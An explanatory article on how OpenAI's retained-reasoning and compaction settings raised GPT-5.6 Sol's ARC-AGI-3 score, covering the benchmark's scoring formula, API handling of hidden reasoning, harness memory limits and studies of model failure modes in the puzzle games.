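# Retaining reasoning across turns and GPT-5.6's gains on ARC-AGI-3

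## The games, the score and the model

On 29 July 2026 OpenAI reported that turning on two settings raised its language model GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the first setting, retained reasoning, keeps the model's earlier thinking available while it plays, and the second, compaction, replaces a long history with a shorter version so that play can continue.

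The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, built ARC-AGI-3 to measure how efficiently a person or a machine learns something new. The two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks used static puzzles in which the test-taker studies a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new case. ARC-AGI-3 provides no examples, so the player has to learn the rules by acting and also work out what counts as winning. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1%, according to its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

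### The format of the games

*How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (Onoda, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) describes each game as a deterministic program with a hidden state that changes only when the player acts. After every action, the program draws its state as a frame of up to 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. People see the frame as a coloured picture, while a language model receives it as text, with a number from 0 to 15 for each cell, in the format set by ARC Prize's *Game Schema*. The model is also told which level it is on and which actions it can take.

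ARC Prize's documentation lists a reset and seven numbered actions. Four of the actions usually stand for up, down, left and right, a fifth has an effect that differs from game to game, and the other two are a click on a chosen cell and an undo. Each game offers only some of these. Where a game accepts clicks, the player learns that clicking is possible but not which of the 4,096 cells will respond. The model's prompt opens with "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." and then describes the format of the reply.

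A game has at least six levels, and the player advances by reaching an unstated goal. The first level is an easy tutorial. Later levels add mechanics or combine earlier ones. A mechanic is a rule with a condition and an effect. In the game BP35, for example, clicking a green support removes it. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 354 mechanics in the 25 public games, and a player needs 320 of them to finish.

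The designers use only ideas they expect everyone to have, such as solid objects, symmetry and gravity, and they exclude letters, digits and conventions like green for "go". This prior knowledge helps players only to a limited extent. Liu and colleagues recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played, and the players recognised a mechanic before it first took effect in just 57 of 1,425 cases. The rest of the learning came during or after the event, from watching the board.

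ARC Prize divides its 135 games into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize uses the 55 semi-private games to test commercial models through their APIs, the interfaces that let outside software send requests to a model, and publishes the scores on its official leaderboard. The other 55 games are fully private and are used in its annual competition. OpenAI's two scores come from the public set. The technical report warns strongly against treating public scores as evidence of progress, since developers can tune their systems to games they have seen. That warning applies more to how high the two scores are than to the difference between them, because the same model played the same games both times.

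It is unclear whether the public games are easier than the others. The April 2026 version of the technical report describes them as easier than the withheld games for both people and machines. ARC Prize's later *Official Testing Policy*, which cites results from September, calls them harder than the semi-private set. Sol's results under ARC Prize's conditions fit the report's description, since it scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the leaderboard.

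### The opening of LS20

The first level of LS20, one of the public games, is a simple maze. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) describes the opening in detail. When the player presses UP, a blue and orange square moves five cells and a yellow bar at the edge of the board changes. From this one press, a newcomer can guess that the square is the player's piece and that the bar counts the moves left.

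A small figure in the lower left corner is the key, and a goal elsewhere on the board has its own figure. The player can enter the goal only when the key matches that figure in shape, colour and orientation. On level 1 the key must be rotated once, and it rotates each time the player steps on a white plus on the floor. Nothing on the board shows that the plus rotates the key, which is some distance away.

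*Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) follows one person and one model through this moment. The person stepped on the plus at the 24th action, saw the key match the goal and paused for 3.6 seconds. Two actions later, the person stepped on the plus again, which undid the match but showed its effect a second time. The model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, matched the key to the goal at its 17th action. It noticed a flash and concluded that it had collected the plus. It then walked to the goal in seven moves and entered, which it could have done under either explanation of the plus. Nine replies after the flash, the model finally wrote that it had never collected anything.

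On level 1 such a mistake is harmless. Level 2 requires three rotations of the key, so a player who thinks the plus is an item to pick up once has to reconsider. Level 3 requires two rotations and a change of colour, level 4 changes of colour and shape, and level 5 all three kinds of change. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes an earlier version of the game that also introduced move refills on level 2. What a player learns about the plus on level 1 stays useful to the end of the game, provided the player remembers it.

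### What the model has in front of it

A person remembers such discoveries without effort, but a language model starts each request with only what it learned in training and the text it receives. It reads and writes text in tokens, which range from a single character to a whole word, and providers charge by the token. The context window is the amount of text the model can take into account at once.

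Frames fill a context window quickly. OpenAI found that its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, uses about one token for each character of a grid, so a full frame of 4,096 cells takes at least 4,096 tokens. In the LS20 recordings that Aioanei and colleagues analysed, the lowest human action counts for the first five levels add up to 200, and 200 frames come to more than 800,000 tokens. Most of that text is repetition. Onoda and colleagues calculated that copying the previous frame gets 98.8% of the cells right, which means only about fifty cells change.

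The harness, the software around the model, has to select what the model reads. It sends the model observations, passes the model's actions to the game and determines how much of the past goes into the next request. A turn is one exchange between the harness and the model. In these games, the model usually receives one frame and returns one action per turn.

Before it acts, a model like Sol writes private reasoning that API users do not see in full. On LS20, a guess about the white plus would first appear in this reasoning. The harness can keep the reasoning in later requests or drop it. ARC Prize's official harness dropped it after every action but kept the visible replies until the history grew too long.

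Another possible explanation for low scores is that models read grids of numbers badly. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of LS20 as raw numbers, and the model used 200 to 300 actions without finishing. When given a picture of the same board, it finished in 12 to 24. He ran this comparison only once, so it can't establish the size of the effect. ARC Prize holds that the format is not an obstacle. The technical report cites a variant of the game TR87 on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% unaided and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, although the frames arrived in the same form. But that harness let the model run Python code over its history, so the result shows that the numbers contain enough information, not how well a model reads them without code. The dispute matters less for OpenAI's comparison. Sol received the frames as text, and difficulty reading them cannot by itself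 explain a gain that came from changing what the model remembered.

### What a wasted action costs

ARC-AGI-3 scores a player by Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), which compares the number of actions the player takes on each level with a human baseline. Only actions that reach the game count, so longer reasoning between moves costs more money but does not itself lower the score.

Write *h* for the human baseline on a level and *a* for the number of actions the model took. If the model completes the level, its level score is

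S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

and if it does not, the level score is zero. Because of the square, a model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline keeps a quarter of the credit, and one that takes ten times as many keeps a hundredth. ARC Prize chose the square because under a plain ratio a player twice as slow as a person would still earn half marks. The limit of 1.15 prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating a game. (The technical report prints the formula with the limit inside the square, which would allow 1.32, but its text gives 115% as the maximum, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* agrees with the text.)

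The game score is an average of the level scores in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 weight 2, and so on. For a game of *n* levels of which the model completes the first *k*,

E = min( (1 + … + k) / (1 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + … + n) )

The first term caps the game's score, so strong play on early levels cannot make up for late levels the model never finished. The benchmark score is the mean of the game scores.

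In the recordings of Aioanei and colleagues, six people finished level 1 of LS20 in 13, 15, 15, 17, 23 and 39 actions. By ARC Prize's rule for an even number of players, the baseline for this small group would be 17. Four plays by the Qwen model took 21, 33, 40 and 46 actions. The quickest would score (17/21)², or 66%, and the slowest (17/46)², or 14%. Level 1 carries 1/28 of the weight in LS20's seven-level game score, so the slowest play's 25 additional actions would lower the game score by 1.9 percentage points. Level 7 carries 7/28, so the same gap there would lower it by 13 points.

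Over a whole game of seven levels, speed and completion combine as follows.

| Levels completed | Actions per level, against the baseline | Game score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | the same | 100% |
| 7 | one and a half times | 44.4% |
| 7 | twice | 25.0% |
| 4 | the same | 35.7% |
| 4 | twice | 8.9% |

A model that wins the whole game at half the human pace thus scores lower than one that plays four levels well and then gets stuck. So 13.3% and 38.3% are not shares of games won. A model that completed every level of every game would score 13.3% if it took about 2.7 times the baseline number of actions on each level, and 38.3% if it took about 1.6 times. Actual runs mix slow levels with unfinished ones, and the total alone does not show how much each lowered the score.

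To save money, ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. The technical report calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level completed that slowly would earn at most 4%. This is true for the level itself, but a model stopped on level 2 also loses its chance at the later levels, which carry most of the weight.

### The human baseline

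At launch, ARC Prize based the baseline for each level on the second-best human player. In April 2026 it switched to the median player and raised the limit on a level score from 100% to 115%, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. The old baseline was so strict that one unlucky guess could decide the score. In at least one level, an early choice ruled out the shortest solution before the player could know better. Together, the two changes raised scores by about half a percentage point. "Median" here means the upper median, which is the third-best of four or five players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) describes the same rule as the median among players who completed the level. Both of Sol's scores date from after the change.

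The baseline counts only players who completed the level, so it is more demanding than a median of all players would be. ARC Prize tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco, giving them a single attempt at each game they played. Its table for the public games lists 342 plays, and players completed every level in 145 of them (42%). Only 2 of 14 players finished BP35, so the baseline for its last level comes from two people. Players who gave up don't affect the baseline for the levels they failed, but they would score zero on those levels. That is why OpenAI could estimate from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%, on a scale where 100% represents human efficiency. Sol scored 38.3%, about ten points below that estimate for first-time players.

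### GPT-5.6 Sol

Sol is the largest of three models in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) introduced it on 26 June as the company's flagship, together with Terra, a cheaper model for everyday work, and Luna, the fastest and least expensive of the three. Only a limited group had access at first. The general release in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, followed on 9 July, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here* (2026). The ARC-AGI-3 result came out on 29 July.

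Newer OpenAI models have since outscored Sol. In ARC Prize's September 2026 tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private games when the harness preserved its reasoning, and at most 62.7% when it had to rely on its own visible notes.

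## 2024 to mid-2026: how APIs came to keep a model's reasoning

Whether a harness can preserve a model's reasoning depends on the API it uses to reach the model. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each request as "independent and stateless". A chatbot seems to remember a conversation only because the software around it resends the whole conversation with each request.

### The Chat Completions API

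For several years most developers reached OpenAI's models through the Chat Completions API. Coffey and Mital (2025), in *Why we built the Responses API*, recall that OpenAI built Chat Completions in a single weekend, after ChatGPT had made conversation the normal way to use a model. A request contains a list of messages, each from the system, the user or the assistant, and the response contains one new assistant message. To continue the conversation, the developer adds that message and the user's next one to the list and sends the whole list again.

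Sending earlier messages back with each request loses nothing as long as they contain everything the model wrote. But in late 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons before it answers. OpenAI hid the reasoning, and the assistant message had no field for it, so developers never got it and could not send it back. On the next request, the model received its earlier answers without the reasoning behind them.

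They also explain that OpenAI hides the reasoning because it can contain invented facts and harmful material that the final answer would leave out, and because competitors could exploit it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had said that OpenAI also wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs such as manipulation of the user. Monitoring works only if OpenAI does not train the reasoning to look acceptable, and OpenAI did not want to show users reasoning without that training. Goedecke argues more bluntly in *The whole point of OpenAI's Responses API* that the newer API exists to help OpenAI hide reasoning.

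The Chat Completions format can be extended to carry reasoning. MiniMax (2025), a Chinese developer of open-weight models (models anyone can download and run), offers a compatible interface with an additional field for reasoning, which developers receive as text and send back with the next request. OpenAI's models lost their reasoning between requests because OpenAI chose not to give it to developers.

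### The Responses API

OpenAI's solution was the Responses API, which can keep the reasoning without showing it. OpenAI's *API blog posts* marked the API's first anniversary in March 2026. Each response is a list of items, such as messages, reasoning and tool calls. A tool call is a request for the harness to run something, such as a search, and return the result.

OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* compares how Chat Completions and the Responses API return a one-sentence story. Chat Completions returns only the story. The Responses API also returns a reasoning item before the story, but that item consists of an identifier and an empty content field. The hidden reasoning can make up most of a model's output. In an example from OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025), o4-mini used 148 output tokens to tell a one-line joke, and 128 of them were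 reasoning.

The developer sends the previous response's ID with the new message to give the model access to its reasoning again. OpenAI looks up that response and the ones before it on its servers, where it stores them for 30 days by default. Developers can also attach requests to a stored conversation, which has no 30-day limit, or keep all the items themselves and resend them in order.

Some customers' rules forbid OpenAI from storing their data. For them, the reasoning item contains an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the developer saves and sends back with the next request. OpenAI decrypts it in memory, uses it to produce the response and discards it without writing it to disk. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models* still told developers to request the encrypted copy, but the API now includes it by default.

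OpenAI bills reasoning as output tokens when the model writes it, even though it is hidden from the user. Each new request in a chain is also billed for all the earlier input, even if the request sends only an ID in its place. Caching lowers this charge when a request begins with the same text as an earlier one, because OpenAI can reuse its processing of that text. For o4-mini, cached input cost 75% less than uncached input. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input rate to put text in the cache and a reduced rate to read it.

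Removing old reasoning interferes with caching, because the new request stops matching the old one at the point where the reasoning used to be. If the model made twenty tool calls after that point, OpenAI has to process all twenty results again. In 2025 OpenAI reported that moving from Chat Completions to the Responses API had raised cache use from 40% to 80% in its tests. Later OpenAI pages describe this as an improvement of 40% to 80%, which is a different claim.

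### Tool calls and user messages

OpenAI counts everything from one user message to the next as a single "user turn", even when the model makes many tool calls in between and the harness must send a separate request for each.

In May 2025, OpenAI's API kept reasoning within a user turn but not beyond it. Between tool calls, o3 and o4-mini could read their earlier reasoning if the developer sent it back. Once the user sent a new message, the API removed the reasoning from earlier user turns, even if the developer had included it. OpenAI said it had trained the models to give their best output without it. The rule confused some developers. In *Responses API Context Management*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one asks whether to discard old reasoning or send everything and let the API ignore it.

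The rule was still in place in June 2026. OpenAI's guide, then written for GPT-5.5, told developers to return every item since the last user message and showed the API discarding reasoning between the steps of a conversation.

OpenAI's *Model guidance* lists "persisted reasoning" among the new features of the GPT-5.6 family. Developers control it with the `reasoning.context` parameter. The value `all_turns` includes reasoning from earlier user turns, while `current_turn` leaves it out, as before. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 models use `all_turns` by default and earlier models use `current_turn`. The parameter has no effect unless the request gives the API access to the earlier items, through an ID, a stored conversation or a full copy. OpenAI recommends `all_turns` for tasks whose goals and assumptions stay stable, and `current_turn` when the earlier reasoning is no longer relevant.

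OpenAI's account of its training also changed. In July 2026, OpenAI wrote that it trains its models with their private reasoning kept in the conversation history, and that ChatGPT and Codex keep it too. A harness that removes GPT-5.6's earlier reasoning therefore runs the model under conditions unlike its training, which was not the case when a harness removed o3's.

Under the old rule, whether a model keeps its reasoning during a game depends on how the harness handles moves. If the harness sends each frame as a user message, every move starts a new user turn, so the model loses its reasoning after each move, even through the Responses API. If the harness sets up the moves as tool calls, the whole game can be one user turn, and the model keeps its reasoning. With GPT-5.6's default, the model keeps its reasoning either way.

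OpenAI still removes reasoning when a developer switches to another model family, a less capable model or another organisation's account. This is partly a safeguard against distillation, the training of one model on another's output. Since GPT-6.2, the API also removes a reasoning item if the developer has edited the history before it, for example by rewriting an old tool result. A harness that shortens old frames to save space could lose the reasoning that follows them. Deleting whole items from the history does not trigger this removal.

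### The context at turn 3

Suppose a model is playing LS20 and the harness sends one frame per turn. At turn 1 the model tests which piece it controls, and at turn 2 it steps on the white plus. The table shows the model's input at the start of turn 3.

| Text in the request | Reasoning retained | Reasoning dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | present | present |
| Frame 1 | present | present |
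| Reasoning 1: the square may be the player's piece, so press UP and see whether it moves | present | absent |
| Reply 1: UP | present | present |
| Frame 2: the square has moved | present | present |
| Reasoning 2: the plus may affect the key, so step on it and watch the key | present | absent |
| Reply 2: LEFT | present | present |
| Frame 3: the key has rotated | present | present |

In both cases the model has the evidence that the key rotated. Without the earlier reasoning, it doesn't have its guess about the plus or its reason for going there, unless it wrote them in its visible reply.

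Retaining reasoning does not make the request much longer, because the frames take up most of it. If each frame takes 4,096 tokens and the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning per turn, then at turn 3 the frames total about 12,300 tokens and the reasoning from the first two turns adds 2,000. The proportion depends on how much the model reasons, which OpenAI says can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per response.

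The cost grows faster than the number of turns, since every request repeats the ones before it. With *f* tokens per frame and *r* tokens of reasoning per turn, *n* turns with retained reasoning use a total input of

f · n(n + 1) / 2 + r · n(n − 1) / 2

For 30 turns at the sizes above, the input totals about 2.3 million tokens, 94% of which repeat text from an earlier request. If all the repeated text came from the cache at o4-mini's discount, the input would cost about 70% less.

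### Compaction

A long game eventually fills the context window, whether or not the harness retains reasoning. One solution is rolling truncation, in which the harness deletes the oldest messages. Another is compaction.

In the Responses API, the developer sets a threshold in tokens (200,000 in one OpenAI example). When the context exceeds it, OpenAI's server compacts the context during the same request, adds a compaction item to the response, removes the old text from the context and lets the model continue. The developer can also ask for compaction at a chosen moment or send the history to a separate endpoint. History sent to that endpoint must still fit in the model's context window.

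The compaction item carries forward what OpenAI calls "key prior state and reasoning" in fewer tokens. It is encrypted, so the user can't read it, but some older items may remain readable beside it. In a sample result from OpenAI, the user's request for a web page about a dog petting cafe remains in plain text, followed by a single encrypted item.

With rolling truncation, anyone with the transcript can tell which messages the model has lost. After compaction, an outside tester knows the model has a summary but not whether it includes, for example, the rule about the white plus. Compaction can preserve only what is in the context when it runs, so if the harness has already dropped the earlier reasoning, the summary can draw only on the frames and visible replies.

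### Other companies' rules

*Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares four providers' rules for handling reasoning. By its account, Anthropic returns a readable summary and an encrypted version of the full reasoning. Anthropic requires developers to send back the reasoning from the current series of tool calls, and its servers remove the reasoning from older turns. Google's Gemini API uses encrypted "thought signatures". It does not check whether those from old turns are present, but Google warns that leaving them out can make the model perform worse.

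DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights, returns the reasoning as plain text. Li and colleagues report that DeepSeek advises developers to discard old reasoning and that its API ignores any they send back. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) reports that a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, does retain earlier reasoning when it is using tools. MiniMax asks developers to send back all of the reasoning.

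Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open-weight models, calls the two main approaches "interleaved" and "preserved" thinking. Interleaved thinking stays in the context until the next user message, while preserved thinking stays across user messages. The company advises developers to run each model the way its maker trained it.

Reasoning does not transfer between providers. Some services forward requests to whichever company's model is available, and Li and colleagues found that these services commonly strip all earlier reasoning. Users may therefore get a less capable model without knowing why.

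### Tests with and without earlier reasoning

OpenAI published its first comparisons in 2025. In May it reported that returning reasoning items improved results by about 3% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of bugs in real software, with the same prompt and setup. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* later reported that on Tau-Bench Retail, in which the model serves a simulated shop customer, GPT-5 scored 73.9% through Chat Completions and 78.2% through the Responses API when requests included the previous response's ID. Coffey and Mital attribute this gain entirely to preserved reasoning. At the time, the API removed reasoning at each new user message, so both results measure the benefit of keeping it between tool calls.

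MiniMax reported larger gains in November 2025 for its model M2.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Reasoning kept | Reasoning removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |
| Tau² | Customer service with tools | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts online | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA | General questions that require tools | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
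| xBench | Web research | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |

MiniMax did not report the number of runs or margins of error, and it published the scores to persuade developers to use its API correctly. Still, the 23-point difference on Tau² is hard to attribute to chance, and it shows how much worse a model can do when developers remove reasoning it relies on.

Independent tests in 2026 had more mixed results. Several used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which checks whether a model calls the right tools in the right order. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that keeping earlier reasoning improved the scores of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models on BFCL's multi-turn tasks by about 2% to 5%.

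Li and colleagues ran the most careful comparison, testing eight open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on BFCL tasks with two to eight user messages each. In one condition they kept all of the model's earlier reasoning, and in another they deleted the reasoning from previous user turns. Both conditions kept the actions, their results and the reasoning from the current user turn. They ran each model three times per condition, and an automatic grader that was not given the condition scored the results.

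The effect of deleting reasoning ranged from a gain of 3.9 percentage points to a loss of 51.3. Model size did not explain this variation, since the effect differed by as much as 51.5 points among the three models with 32 billion parameters. Li and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to deletion depends on the specific model version and that developers should measure it again for every new version. A large effect in GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore be within the range seen in other models, but testing other models could not have predicted it.

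The benefit of retaining reasoning also depends on the task. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested Qwen models on tasks that required tracking a changing state, and counted failures of tracking as violations. When a model could reason afresh at each turn, access to its old reasoning made little difference to the number of violations. When it could not, full retention prevented 3.5 violations per 100 decisions for Qwen3-8B and 8.25 for Qwen3.5-9B. So new reasoning can largely replace old reasoning on short tasks. In sixteen-turn episodes, however, retention lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate by 2.8 percentage points even though the model was also reasoning afresh. Keeping only its visible replies had no such effect.

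In open-ended conversation, retaining reasoning hurt results more often than it helped. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* tested Qwen3.8-Flash on pursuing goals in four kinds of dialogue, with 2,613 additional conversations in which the model kept its earlier reasoning. Average results fell with retention in social role-play, emotional support and persuading people to donate, and rose only in bargaining, where the model's average margin went from 0.51 to 0.57. Retention also did not reliably reduce the amount of reasoning, since the model reasoned less per decision in two of the four settings and more in the other two.

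Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, found that deleting reasoning could improve results on long office, coding, security and web tasks. They used a second model to identify the most predictable passages in DeepSeek V4 Flash's reasoning and removed about 80% of the passages after each step. The average score on 260 tasks rose from 0.699 to 0.718, and input fell by 25.5%. Deleting all the reasoning did not necessarily give the shortest run, because each deletion can change what the model does next.

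Their explanation is that a model no longer needs its reasoning once the conclusions are recorded elsewhere. When a conclusion existed only in the reasoning, the model later had to work it out again, reason further or change its plan in 67.3% of cases, compared with 36.2% when the conclusion was also in a file, code or a tool's output. This gap could reflect differences in task difficulty, so Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of deleting reasoning. Deleting the latest reasoning lowered the model's score, but deleting reasoning after the model had written the relevant code did not change it. This may also be why OpenAI and MiniMax both measured only small gains on SWE-bench, where much of what the model works out ends up in its code.

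## March to July 2026: low scores under the official harness

Unlike a coding agent, a model playing ARC-AGI-3 has no files where it can store its conclusions. Under ARC Prize's official harness, it could carry a conclusion from one turn to the next only by writing it in its visible reply.

### What the harness sent and kept

The April 2026 version of *ARC-AGI-3* said that ARC Prize's official leaderboard would use no harness, meaning no software with strategies or tools designed for the games. ARC Prize still needed a program to send the frames and store the history, and it published that program as open source. The program gave every model the same prompt and, by default, no tools such as code execution or web search.

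Some actions trigger an animation and produce several frames at once. *VISTA* (2026), which reran the official harness to compare it with its own picture-based one, reports that the official harness keeps up to seven intermediate frames in such cases.

The model could answer in free text of any length, and the harness carried out the last action named in the reply. ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* also permitted a reply in JSON, a structured data format, containing exactly one action. If the JSON was malformed, the harness prompted the model again.

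The harness then added the reply to the history without the private reasoning behind it. According to OpenAI, the explanations Sol wrote alongside its moves were brief.

In the game LP85, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol had to move tiles along connected tracks. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, an article in Alberto's AI newsletter, reproduces a passage from Sol that ARC Prize had picked out. Sol wrote "Park the lower color-11 tile one step right", explained that a vertical loop could then move another tile without disturbing the first, and ended with a click. The passage appears to be a visible reply, which would have stayed in the history, but without any alternatives that Sol had privately considered and rejected before writing it.

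### The change of prompt in June

The original prompt ended with the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." This was the model's only hint that it could use its replies as a memory. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (1 June 2026) reported that GPT and Gemini models did not use their replies this way. They returned only an action, such as "ACTION1", while other models wrote their reasoning in their replies. A GPT model therefore began each turn with a list of frames and button presses, with no explanation of them.

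ARC Prize rewrote the prompt to tell models explicitly that they could carry context forward. It said it made the change because bare actions limited what its analysts could learn from a run. The new prompt also gave GPT and Gemini models a reason to write notes for later turns.

ARC Prize did not retest the six models it had already scored, because it estimated the cost at $40,000. These appear to be the six with earlier published scores, which are the four launch models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 was therefore tested with the old prompt and Sol with the new one. The increase from GPT-5.5's 0.43% to Sol's 7.78% reflects both a newer model and a clearer prompt, and it is impossible to tell from these two scores how much each contributed.

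In the same announcement, ARC Prize said it would set a firm limit on spending per game because Claude Opus 4.8 had exceeded the $10,000 budget for a full test. A spending limit can end a game early, and a model that thinks at length before each move reaches the limit after fewer moves. Sol's test at maximum effort nevertheless cost close to $20,000, according to Alberto.

The memory rules seem to have stayed the same when ARC Prize began calling the official harness the Standard harness in September. *When the harness decides success* (2026), an October paper, describes the Standard harness as keeping observations and visible replies, leaving out reasoning, and dropping the oldest turns when the context fills. OpenAI described the official harness the same way in July. By these accounts, the Standard harness is the official harness with the June prompt.

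### How much the model could remember

OpenAI found that the harness deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. *VISTA* gives the limit as 175,000 tokens. The two limits are nearly the same for frames, but a token limit would leave somewhat more room for notes, because a token of English prose usually covers several characters.

The number of turns that fit depends on how much text each turn adds. If the harness writes each cell with *c* characters, an action produces *m* frames and the visible reply has *v* characters, then the number of turns in the window is

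N = 175,000 / (4,096 · c · m + v)

| Characters per cell | Frames per action | Characters in the reply | Whole turns in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 42 |
| 1 | 1 | 300 | 39 |
| 1 | 1 | 2,000 | 28 |
| 2 | 1 | 300 | 20 |
| 1 | 7 | 300 | 6 |

The top row is the most generous case, with full-sized frames, no separators between cells and no notes. A comma or space after each cell halves the number of turns that fit in the window. Notes also displace some of the model's history, though much less than the frames do. A reply of 300 characters, about fifty words, removes three turns from the window.

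Many levels last longer than a window of 42 turns. ARC Prize allows up to five times as many actions as the human baseline, so any level with a baseline of nine or more actions can outlast the window. On DC22, one of the public games, Opus 4.7 played 295 actions without working out which object it controlled. Opus 4.8 took about 490 actions on that game's fourth level, and by the end it could see less than a tenth of them. GPT-6 Astra was still playing the game WA30 at frame 708, when it wrote a note that ARC Prize quotes.

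First levels are shorter than later ones. A model that finished level 1 of LS20 within 39 actions, as all six people in the recordings did, could still have the whole level in context at the end. Rolling truncation therefore harms play mostly on later levels, which carry the most weight in the score. The loss of private reasoning affects play from the second turn on.

### The scores

Frontier AI scored 0.26% when ARC Prize (2026) launched the benchmark on 25 March. The table shows ARC Prize's verified scores for individual models through July, all from the semi-private games. The July dates come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

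| Date | Model | Score | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | original |
| Launch | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.40% | original |
| Launch | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% | original |
| Launch | Grok 4.20 | 0.10% | original |
| By 1 May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | original |
| By 1 May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | original |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | revised |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | revised |
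| 16 July | Grok 4.5 | 0.32% | revised |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | revised |

The scores below 1% reflect very little successful play. GPT-5.5's 0.43% over 55 games amounts to a total of about 24 percentage points of game score. A model that finishes only the first level of a six-level game, at the human pace, earns 1/21 of that game's score, or 4.8%. GPT-5.5's result is equivalent to about five such first levels, and Opus 4.7's to about two. ARC Prize runs each model only once, so the order of these early models is weak evidence of which is better.

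Sol's score of 7.78% is equivalent to about four perfect games out of 55. According to Alberto, Sol was the first frontier model to solve a whole game in ARC Prize's verified tests. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in ARC Prize's own test at maximum reasoning effort. Opus 4.8 had scored 4.9% on the same games.

Opus 5 passed Sol after fifteen days with a score of 30.16%, equivalent to between sixteen and seventeen perfect games. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that there was only time to test the model at high effort, one setting below the maximum, so this may not be its best score. Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten before, and The Decoder reports that it played four of them at or above human level.

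ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to better logical reasoning. The Decoder adds that the model translated games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections. If it wrote those equations in its visible replies, the harness carried them forward, and the score partly measures skill at taking notes. Either way, if the harness handled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models the same way, Opus 5's result shows that a model could score 30% with only its visible notes to rely on. The Decoder later reported a dispute over whether the APIs ARC Prize used for the two companies had the same features.

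### What ARC Prize found in 160 replays

On 1 May 2026, before Sol's public release, ARC Prize published *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a study of 160 recorded games by the two models. Low scores alone do not show what went wrong, so the study compares the models' reasoning at each step with a correct strategy for the game.

ARC Prize downloaded the logs of every public game the two models had played and wrote a winning strategy for each game. It then asked two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, to find where each model's reasoning departed from the strategy. It looked for patterns across all the games of one model, then across both models, and a person checked the findings. These findings are interpretations with examples. ARC Prize calls the first of its three failure modes the most common but does not say how often any occurred.

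In that first failure mode, the model identifies what an action does but does not work out how the effect helps it win. In CD82, the player rotates a container and dips it in paint to copy a pattern shown in the top left corner. Opus 4.7 had identified by step 4 that ACTION3 rotated the container, and by step 6 it had observed ACTION5 apply the paint. It never combined the two into a plan to turn the container the right way and then dip it, and it scored 0%.

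The second is a false analogy with a game from the training data. GPT-5.5 mistook LS20 for Breakout, an arcade game in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball and paddle. LS20 has a bar and coloured blocks, but the player wins by matching the key to the goal. GPT-5.5 wasted its actions playing by Breakout's rules and also scored 0%.

The third failure is winning a level for the wrong reason. Opus 4.7 solved the first level of KA59 in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. That level could be won despite the mistake, but the second required the player to match shapes and push them. Opus 4.7 kept clicking on targets to "fill" them and never completed the level. Its score for the game was 2.04%, all of it from level 1.

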